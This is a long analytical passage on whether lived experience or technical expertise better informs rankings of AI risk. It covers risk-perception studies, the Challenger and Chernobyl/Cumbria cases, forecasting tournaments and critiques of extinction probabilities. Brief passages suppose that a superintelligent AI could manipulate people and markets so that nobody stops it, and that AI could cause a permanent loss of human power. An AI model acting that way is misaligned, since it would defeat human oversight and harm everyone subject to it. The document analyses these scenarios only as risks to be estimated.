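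In a 1994 paper, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz analysed a survey in which 1,512 Americans rated 25 environmental health hazards, such as nuclear waste and pesticides. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women and people of colour, a pattern researchers later called the white male effect. It came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low, while the rest gave much the same answers as everybody else. That 30% were better educated, richer and more conservative than average. They also trusted institutions more and were less keen to let ordinary citizens make decisions about risks.

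Flynn and his colleagues suggested that white men may see less danger because they create, control and benefit from so much of the technology in question. If this applied to AI, a panel of privileged white men would understate the risk of catastrophe along with every other risk. The public surveys fit this prediction fairly well, since women and poorer people worry more about AI. But the prediction contradicts the charge that such men exaggerate the risk of extinction.

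Later studies found that being white and male is only part of the explanation. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic and Mertz, published a survey of about 1,800 Americans that also measured their cultural values. The men who dismissed environmental dangers and the dangers of guns tended to favour social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. Kahan and colleagues argued that people play down a danger when taking it seriously would threaten an activity that gives their group its status. In 2011 Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid reported that men and women in Sweden, a more equal country, saw similar levels of risk, but that people with foreign backgrounds saw more than native Swedes.

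Kahan's explanation could predict bias in either direction on an AI panel. An executive whose status depends on selling AI would have a motive to play down its dangers, and a safety researcher whose reputation depends on those dangers would have a motive to play them up, even if the two were the same age, sex and race and had attended the same university. The white male effect probably describes the executive better, since people who choose a career preventing catastrophe are unlikely to come from the 30% who see hardly any risk.

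Critics could still use the effect if they changed their claim. A ranking depends on how risks compare, so a panel could put extinction too high without exaggerating it, simply by understating other harms more. Here are some invented scores for how dangerous people think two risks are, out of 10:

| Who gives the scores | Biased hiring software | Runaway AI | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the panel | 6 | 5 | Biased hiring software |
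| A panel that halves every score | 3 | 2.5 | Biased hiring software |
| A panel that mainly discounts harms to other people | 2 | 4 | Runaway AI |

The panel in the bottom row takes runaway AI less seriously than outsiders do but still ranks it first. Critics would be right that the panel had distorted the ranking, even though its members had not exaggerated the risk of extinction.

Flynn's results don't show that white men discount in this selective way. Pesticides and nuclear waste can harm white men as well as anyone else, and the 30% rated those risks low too. To test the revised claim, researchers would need to ask enough people of each race and sex to rate discrimination and extinction on the same scale. If the claim is right, white men's ratings would fall further below other people's for discrimination than for extinction.

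## What lived experience can show about unprecedented risks

Defenders of risk rankings can grant that affected people know a great deal about present harms and still deny that they know anything special about a disaster that has never happened. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People get an epistemic advantage from living under a social arrangement, as claimants do under a welfare system.
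2. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.
3. Therefore no group has an epistemic advantage in judging how likely an AI catastrophe is.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price makes the related point that nobody can learn about novel risks by trial and error, and he advises decision makers to listen to experts instead. But he thinks people can become better sources of advice through "training, experience or simple insight", and he doesn't discuss standpoint theory, so the argument's conclusion is not his.

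The conclusion is too broad as stated. Virologists haven't lived through an engineered pandemic either, but they can judge how likely one is better than most people can. Defenders probably mean only that nobody has an advantage *from lived experience*, which would be enough to answer standpoint theory.

Even this narrower conclusion needs another premise. The first premise is about arrangements, while a catastrophe is an event. But the companies, contractors and regulators that might let one happen already exist, and people work for them, complain to them and depend on them now. Defenders therefore have to add that none of this experience bears on how likely the catastrophe is, which is much harder to believe.

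### Knowing part of a disaster in advance

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. No shuttle had exploded before, but engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had predicted how it could happen. As Price recounts, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the weather was too cold. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers when NASA officials objected.

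The engineers needed technical training to know how the seals behaved in the cold. They also learned that their managers would give way under pressure from a customer, which an office assistant who knew nothing about seals could have learned just by working there. The managers' tendency to give way affected the chance of an explosion, because the launch went ahead only after they did so.

Boisjoly's case shows that people can have good evidence about part of a disaster that nobody has lived through. The comparison with AI is limited, because Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part that failed, and Price points out that today's AI researchers have a much less direct link to the future systems they worry about.

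### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In 1986, the Chernobyl nuclear accident spread radioactive caesium across Europe, and thunderstorms washed some of it onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) uses interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, to examine what happened when government scientists told them what to do. The study has become a standard case for the value of local knowledge, though the farmers were right about some things and wrong or ignorant about others.

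The UK government first said that the Chernobyl fallout would have no effect. On 20 June 1986 it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, expecting the ban to last three weeks. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep across the country (Nisbet 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

The three-week forecast had a sensible basis. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. In May, officials had found 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. A lamb at 1,500 that ate clean grass would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks.

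But the grass was still contaminated. The scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, because the lowland clay soils in their research did. Upland soil is acid and peaty, so the caesium stayed mobile and the grass kept taking it up. As the lambs grazed, they replaced the caesium they excreted. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The Food Standards Agency's *Post Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* give 1 June 2012 as the date when farmers in England and Wales could move sheep without monitoring, 26 years after the ban began.

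Scientists, not the farmers, found the mistake in this forecast over the next two years, because contamination stayed high and they had to look for the reason. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known all along and that the government had ignored their warnings. If so, the forecasters could have avoided the mistake by listening to scientists in another field.

The farmers did correct the practical advice that scientists based on the forecast. Officials told them to keep lambs a little longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew that hill farms have very little valley grass, and one told Wynne that the extra sheep would reduce it to a desert in days, which would also harm the next year's breeding. Scientists also tested whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the ground would bind the caesium, and fenced sheep into small plots for the experiment. The farmers warned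 that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the results. The scientists ignored the warning, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

### The dispute over Sellafield

Many farmers also suspected that the caesium had not come from Chernobyl. The Sellafield nuclear complex stands on the coast near their farms, and in 1957 a reactor fire there had spread radioactive material over much the same hills. Government scientists had a good way to test this, because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 is about two to one in fresh fuel like Chernobyl's and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. The scientists said that the ratio on the hills clearly pointed to Chernobyl, but they later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from there.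 The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The farmers could not have worked this out from the ratio, since they had no training in radiation physics. They reasoned from what they knew about the authorities. Officials had kept much about the 1957 fire secret, and when farmers asked for pre-Chernobyl measurements from the high hills, the ministry sent them data from the coast. The same officials had already been very confident, and wrong, about the three weeks.

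The farmers who thought some of the contamination predated Chernobyl were right, but those who blamed Sellafield for all of it were mistaken. Wynne also quotes a farmer who said many people believed the authorities had been waiting for an accident to blame. Distrust gave the farmers good reason to ask for more data, but they couldn't work out from distrust alone how much of the caesium was there before the accident.

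Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reject the phrase "lay expertise" for cases like this. They call the farmers "experience-based experts", whose specialist knowledge is uncertified and belongs to a small group rather than the general public. They also credit the farmers with a separate skill they call discrimination. Through years of dealing with Sellafield, the farmers had learned to doubt its statements more than an outsider would.

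This shows that the first premise of the defenders' argument is too narrow. The farmers' knowledge of sheep came from skilled work, and they would have had it even if every official had treated them well. Their discernment fits the premise better, because it came from living beside a powerful and secretive institution.

Collins and Evans go further and say that the farmers had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive land. That seems too generous. Hardly anyone had measured radioactivity on the high hills before 1986, so the farmers had no way to link anything they noticed about their sheep to contamination.

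The case therefore supports critics of AI risk rankings less than they sometimes want, but it does refute the idea that lived experience is irrelevant to a new hazard. The fallout was new to the official forecasters and largely new to the farmers, but the sheep, the grass and the ministry managing the fallout were all familiar. An AI catastrophe might have fewer familiar parts, so a panel needs to know which parts are familiar.

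### Splitting a tail risk into steps

A panel can estimate a tail risk by dividing it into steps that must all happen. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a dangerous capability will exist by some date. If it does, they see a 0.2 chance that a company will deploy it without proper checks. If that happens too, they see a 0.1 chance that nobody will correct the failure in time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

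The panel then hears from people who have dealt with AI companies and regulators. Data labellers describe complaints that nobody answered, and claimants describe a regulator that took four years to reply. None of them knows anything about dangerous capabilities, but their testimony is evidence of whether companies will skip checks and whether anyone will step in. If it raises the chance that companies skip checks to 0.5 and the chance that nobody steps in to 0.3, the chance of catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, or 7.5%. Testimony can also lower these figures, for example if nurses report that hospitals test new software thoroughly and withdraw faulty tools within a day.

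| | First estimate | After reports of ignored complaints | After reports of checks that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability exists | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A company deploys it without checks | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nobody corrects the failure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 7.5% | 0.25% |
| Expected deaths if it would kill 10 million people | 100,000 | 750,000 | 25,000 |

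Affected people's testimony can move catastrophe up the list, contrary to what some critics expect, as the middle column shows. In the first worked example, health workers' reports raised the deaths from a present harm from 10,000 to 50,000. If the same health workers also showed that regulators ignore warnings, the expected deaths from the tail risk could rise from 100,000 to 750,000. The tail risk would then have 15 times the expected deaths of the present harm, up from 10 times before the testimony. Weak regulators make both harms worse, so a panel that used the testimony only for the present harm would miss what it implies about the tail risk.

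This testimony also bears on a popular reason for not worrying about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the view that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI system. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Whether people would refrain from building such a system, or turn it off, depends partly on how companies and governments respond to warnings. The parents whom the Dutch tax authority ignored for years have experienced a government's failure to respond.

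The paper also discusses human frailty, including recklessness among a technology's users and self-interest or lack of foresight among its regulators. Some sceptics argue that AI is dangerous only because of such failings. If they are right, people who have seen these failings up close should have more influence on estimates of catastrophic risk.

### How far testimony should move the numbers

A panel could reach 0.5 and 0.3 systematically, by combining its first estimates with the cases people describe to it. Suppose it gives its first estimate of 0.2 that a company skips the checks the same weight as ten past cases, two of which involved skipped checks. The people it consults then describe ten more cases, and the company skipped the checks in eight. Together that makes 10 out of 20, or 0.5. Its first estimate of 0.1 that a failure goes uncorrected likewise counts as one uncorrected failure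 in ten. If five of ten further failures went uncorrected, the total is 6 out of 20, or 0.3.

People usually report what went wrong, so their complaints can give a misleading picture of how often companies skip checks. Imagine that companies deploy 100 systems and skip the checks on 20 of them. People complain about 40% of the unchecked systems and 2.5% of the others. Eight of the panel's ten cases then involve skipped checks, just as before, but the true rate is still 0.2. To avoid this mistake, the panel would need to choose cases at random from a list of all deployed systems and ask the people affected what happened. Their testimony is still essential because the company's own records may not show skipped checks.

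Even a fair sample may not apply to future systems. The scientists in Cumbria went wrong by applying sound research on clay to peat. A panel makes the same kind of leap when it uses the record of benefits software to predict how a company would handle a model that could design a pathogen. The company might take far more care because the danger is obvious, or less because a rival is about to release something similar. The panel should therefore give more weight to testimony from people who have worked at the companies that would build such a model, including contractors and junior staff.

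The estimated chance that correction fails is the most fragile. Someone who has seen a hospital withdraw a faulty tool has seen people correct software that doesn't resist. *Examining Popular Arguments* argues that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field, could manipulate people and markets, so plans to stop it after it exists are unpromising. Humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly. If that is right, a good record of fixing ordinary software is weak evidence that people could fix a superintelligence, and it should not lower the estimate much. A bad record is more informative, since institutions that can't fix simple failures are unlikely to manage hard ones.

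Lived experience cannot inform the panel's 0.5 probability that a dangerous capability will exist by a given date. That depends on how AI methods develop, and a claimant's struggle with a welfare office is no evidence about it. This probability also limits how much all the other testimony can raise the estimated chance of catastrophe. Even if every company skipped every check and nobody ever corrected anything, the chance would be 50% for this panel, and 0.01% for a panel that put the chance of the capability at one in 10,000. Most of the disagreement between people who fear extinction and people who think it absurd may be about the probability of the capability. If so, the question is how well technologists can judge it.

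Splitting the risk lets each witness see which number her evidence is supposed to change. It doesn't make the first number any more reliable, and a panel that invents three probabilities could be as wrong as one that invents a single probability. Collins and Evans similarly argue that two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them learns enough about the other's field to understand it. They suggest that the sheep farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a scientist from Greenpeace. A labeller can contribute to the estimate without learning probability if someone on the panel understands her work well enough to see what her report implies.

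### Why severity and fair shares are easier

Lived experience is more useful for judging how bad a catastrophe would be than how likely it is, because different causes can lead to the same kind of loss. A farmer whose flock starved because of a government ban knows a good deal about what it would be like to lose a flock to a failure of AI-controlled supply chains, even if she thinks such a failure will never happen. She would need to know how the systems work to judge how likely the failure is, but her knowledge of farming is most of what she needs to judge how it would affect her.

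In Cumbria, officials measured the problem in becquerels. That was the right measure of the danger to people who ate the meat, but farmers bore most of the harm from the restrictions. When the government let them sell contaminated sheep that were marked with paint and could not yet be slaughtered, the price of marked sheep collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought the sheep cheaply, kept them on cleaner pasture until the caesium had left their bodies, and sold them at a large profit. Hill farmers who had followed the scientists' advice to wait lost their right to compensation because they had not sold within the required period.

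These facts bear on how bad the restrictions were, who should have paid for them, and whether they were worth keeping. Nisbet reports that independent consultants conducted surveys in 2010 and 2011 and found that, without any controls, the most exposed consumers would receive an average dose of less than 0.09 millisieverts a year. The usual reference level for such situations is 1 millisievert a year. Physicists could estimate the dose, but they needed to learn from the farmers what harm the restrictions had done.

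The farmers disagreed about how heavy that burden was. Nisbet writes that some younger ones, who had grown up with the restrictions, saw the testing as a "necessary evil" that kept customers confident in the meat, and thought their own troubles were minor compared with those of Ukrainians near the reactor. A panel that asked only one generation would have been misled about severity.

People without technical knowledge can discuss fair distribution even more easily, because judging it does not require a forecast. Collins and Evans separate the right to contribute to a technical judgment, which depends on expertise, from the political rights that people have as citizens or because a decision affects them. On their view, a hill farmer needs no knowledge of caesium to object that lowland farmers made money from her losses. Similarly, people could argue that an AI risk should rank higher because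 it falls on those who gain least from AI, without claiming that it is more likely than the panel thinks.

Lived experience is least able to show how severe a risk is when that risk is extinction. People who have lost families or homes can help others understand part of how terrible it would be. But nobody can settle from experience how much it matters that no one would be born afterwards.

### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

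Some writers reject the claim that nobody has lived through a catastrophe of the relevant kind. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonialism what many others most dread about the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural breakdown. On his account, they already see themselves as living after an apocalypse. If he is right, treating today's dangers as unprecedented plays down both the violence of colonialism and what its survivors learned.

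The chapter aims this argument at Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk covers only dangers to humanity as a whole. In his 2002 essay, he gave genocide that wipes out a people as an example of a "local terminal" risk, not an existential one. He wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

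Bostrom's distinction leads to an obvious objection. When a community's world ends, people can report what it was like because some of them survived, and they can rebuild because a wider world remains. Extinction would leave no survivors and no wider world. What a community learned about recovering from conquest is therefore not evidence about whether an AI system will kill everyone, and humanity's survival of past genocides doesn't make future extinction more or less likely.

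Survivors' reports can also make recovery look easier than it is. Suppose ten peoples each faced destruction and four disappeared. Everyone who can testify today belongs to one of the other six, so a panel that asked only witnesses about their own peoples would hear only of survival. Bostrom notes that several Native American nations were annihilated.

*Endgame Philosophy* answers that genocide does threaten the species, because those who commit it seek to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, and that nothing in human nature prevents people from doing this again. This seems to stretch the word "threaten". People who commit genocide usually intend to survive it themselves, and their willingness to kill one group is weak evidence that everyone will die. But it is some evidence about the people who might deploy a dangerous AI system. Someone who regards certain lives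 as worthless has less reason to hold back a weapon that would mainly kill those people, and descendants of people who suffered from such contempt may recognise it early.

The objection is also much weaker for tail risks that stop short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human power. Colonised peoples know a great deal about living under rulers with better weapons and different aims. Whyte's list could help a panel describe how such a loss would unfold, perhaps over decades, through lost land and work as well as killing. The comparison isn't exact, since colonial governments were made up of people who needed labour and could feel shame, whereas an AI system might not.

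Past catastrophes can also inform severity scales. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used for physical harm, the destruction of a people of 5,000 would get the same "severe" score as the deaths of 5,000 strangers in different countries. A panel that had listened to Whyte might decide that the end of a people, with its language and law, is a different harm from the same number of separate deaths, and add a separate column for it.

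*Endgame Philosophy* accuses researchers on existential risk of largely ignoring studies of genocide. In 2013 Bostrom lamented that a database of academic papers listed far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. A search of the same database in March 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Studies of genocide can't show whether an AI system will escape human control, but some describe how governments ignored warnings of mass killing, so a panel estimating the chance that nobody corrects a failure in time would have good reason to read them.

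## Whether technologists judge unprecedented risks better

When defenders say that nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, critics can reply that technologists haven't either, so an engineer has no more authority from experience than a data labeller does. Technologists usually base their claim to authority instead on understanding how AI works and judging what it will soon be able to do. The dates of some of their forecasts have now passed, so anyone can check how accurate those judgments were.

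### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were either experts on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

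Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. These were the median forecasts of the 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts who answered the questions on AI:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
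|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

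Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts was about what very powerful AI would do once it existed, not whether it would exist. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high afterwards.

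About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, though nobody has tested this.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a median of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that was only five people. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they predicted one another accurately. Hadshar says this may just reflect a small social circle whose members often discuss forecasts.

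The disagreement affected the ranking of risks less than the table suggests. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between risks to humanity's survival, both groups gave AI the largest share. The definition of disaster affected the ranking more. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

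### Why the Delphi figure is so much higher

The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% on average (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament range of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same year, so the panel's average is about 61 times as high as the top of that range and 2,150 times as high as the bottom.

Different definitions could account for much of this gap. The tournament defines a catastrophe as an event that kills about 800 million people, while the Delphi scale requires only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. Someone could consistently give the first event a probability of 0.35% and the second 21.5% if she thought that one in 61 disasters of the Delphi kind would kill a tenth of humanity. To match the superforecasters' figure, the proportion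 would have to be one in 2,150, which is not absurd if most of the disasters she has in mind are financial.

But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the tournament, and the experts' figure for 2030 was still 35 times the superforecasters'.

Saeri and colleagues also report a mean, whereas Hadshar reports medians. If seven experts say 5% and three say 60%, their mean is 21.5% but their median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a median might have been much lower. They also concede that specialists in AI risk may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record, and that research on long-range forecasting often finds that specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities.

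The form of a question can greatly change the answers. A commenter on the institute's announcement points out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds ("one in a million") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute doubted that this would affect tournament participants as much, but said there was little research on low-probability forecasts. The Delphi experts also answered in percentages, which make 5% easier to write down than 0.01%.

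A newer survey suggests that the date of the Delphi study is not the main explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, that survey asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that would kill more than 10% of people. If the figures answer that question, as they seem to, experts in 2026 gave almost the same probability for 2030 as experts did in 2022, with only about half as much time left.

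### How well experts predicted AI progress

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
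| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the experts had given each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. This is some evidence that technologists know more about the pace of AI. It is weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because all four outcomes can be explained by AI improving faster than most people expected.

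Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Experts were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect quick progress in their own technology, which was a good guess for AI but a bad one for hydrogen.

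Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, with accuracy that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is a reason not to replace a panel's forecasters with people chosen only for their social position. However, the individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

Experts have not always predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and experts underestimated it even more. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up for 2023.

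The same thing happened with a late 2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

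The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure estimates the longest software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

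Forecasts of when AI will match people have changed too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers fell from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. It leaves open whether the researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of predicting it 15 to 25 years ahead.

The strongest counterexample is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scores the forecasts that 421 people made in an online survey about the year ahead. Most of them were junior, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecast was also nearly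 exact for a test of machine-learning research, but too high for one of software engineering. So worried people do not necessarily forecast badly, but these forecasters did less well outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, when about 0.6% did.

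### What benchmark accuracy shows about catastrophe

A benchmark score is evidence about only one step towards catastrophe, whether a dangerous capability will exist. Technologists with a good record on benchmarks have a better claim to estimate how likely that step is, and affected people's testimony cannot supply that estimate. The same record is much weaker evidence about how companies will use the capability or how governments will respond.

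The tournament's superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and their later answers give a rough idea of how much that error matters. If they became certain that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, those answers imply that their estimate of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to about 1%. That is still half of the experts' original 2%, and a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption. Faster progress than either group imagined might raise both estimates further, but it would not show which group was right about the consequences.

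The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. Few of the questions were about AI, and none was about AI killing people, so a longer record might still reveal a connection. For now, a panel can't use participants' accuracy on the MATH question to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

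### Whether policy should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a good basis for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster might justify an estimate in three ways. She could count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough. She could rely on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use the frequency of small asteroids to calculate the risk from large ones, but there is no such theory of AI and politics. Or she could ask people to trust her judgment because of her record.

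Narayanan and Kapoor think that checking forecasters' track records fails because no realistic record can reveal someone who exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the better forecaster ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. If they forecast the same events, the first number falls to roughly 100,000, which is still far more than the 172 questions in the tournament.

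Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be overestimates. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and in parts of the safety community a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a sign of commitment. They say forecasters also overlap heavily with effective altruists, although the 9% figure suggests that this was less true of the tournament's superforecasters than of its experts. Their deepest objection is that a government that restricts what people may build should be able to justify the restriction to them, and it can't do so with a number that has no method behind it.

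In 2026 they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel of AI experts. They think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can be useful, because people can soon check them against what happened.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim about likelihood without a number. The reply argues that numbers make such claims easier to compare. Its example is someone who puts extinction at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled attack will shut down the US power grid, and would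 raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if that happened.

These figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her stated estimate. The mistake supports the reply's argument, since nobody could have found it if she had only called the risk "negligible". But consistent numbers can all be wrong, so being able to check them for consistency doesn't make her estimate reliable.

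The strongest part of the reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the risk. If it does nothing, it acts as though the risk were too small to justify the cost of reducing it, and one can calculate how small. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and the government normally spends up to $5 million to save a life. Preventing it would then be worth $50 trillion.

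| Policy | Cost | Effect on the risk | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI laboratories | $1 billion | Halves it | 0.004% |
| Halting AI development | $10 trillion | Removes it | 20% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 10% should both support the monitoring and oppose the halt, so their disagreement doesn't matter in this example. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. They add that such policies should help even if the risk is negligible, which is a stricter test than the table applies. A reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

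### The argument from interest

If nobody can show that an estimate is right, critics may ask who gains from it. But rejecting a claim just because of its source is the genetic fallacy. An executive who says AI could kill everyone may be right, even if the statement raises his company's share price.

A source's interests matter when people have to rely on the source's word. Readers can check an engineer's step-by-step argument without knowing who pays her, but if she only says "10%", they have to trust her judgment, so anything that might have distorted it is relevant. The less support an estimate has, the more it depends on the person giving it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism strengthens the argument from interest. Defenders of a ranking can answer the charge of self-interest by publishing their reasons, but not by pointing to their expertise.

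Technologists have differing interests in how AI risks are judged. A warning that a product could end humanity also makes the product sound powerful. A large company may want strict safety rules because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't, while another company may fear the same rules and play down the danger. Safety researchers depend on funders who worry about catastrophe, researchers who study discrimination depend on funders who care about discrimination, and professional sceptics have reputations to protect.

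A panel would need to know what an executive's company wants before it could decide how far to believe his warning about AI. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the executive warns that it is. If warnings attract investors, he might give one 50% of the time when the model is dangerous and 40% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, and the panel's estimate should rise only to about 12%. If his company is lobbying against regulation, he might warn 20% of the time when the model is dangerous and 2% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is then 10, and the estimate should rise to about 53%.

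In practice, it is often hard to tell which way a technologist's interests might bias their risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Anthropic sells AI, so he has reasons both to sound alarmed and to sound reassuring. A panel can't tell from his interest alone whether 25% is too high or too low.

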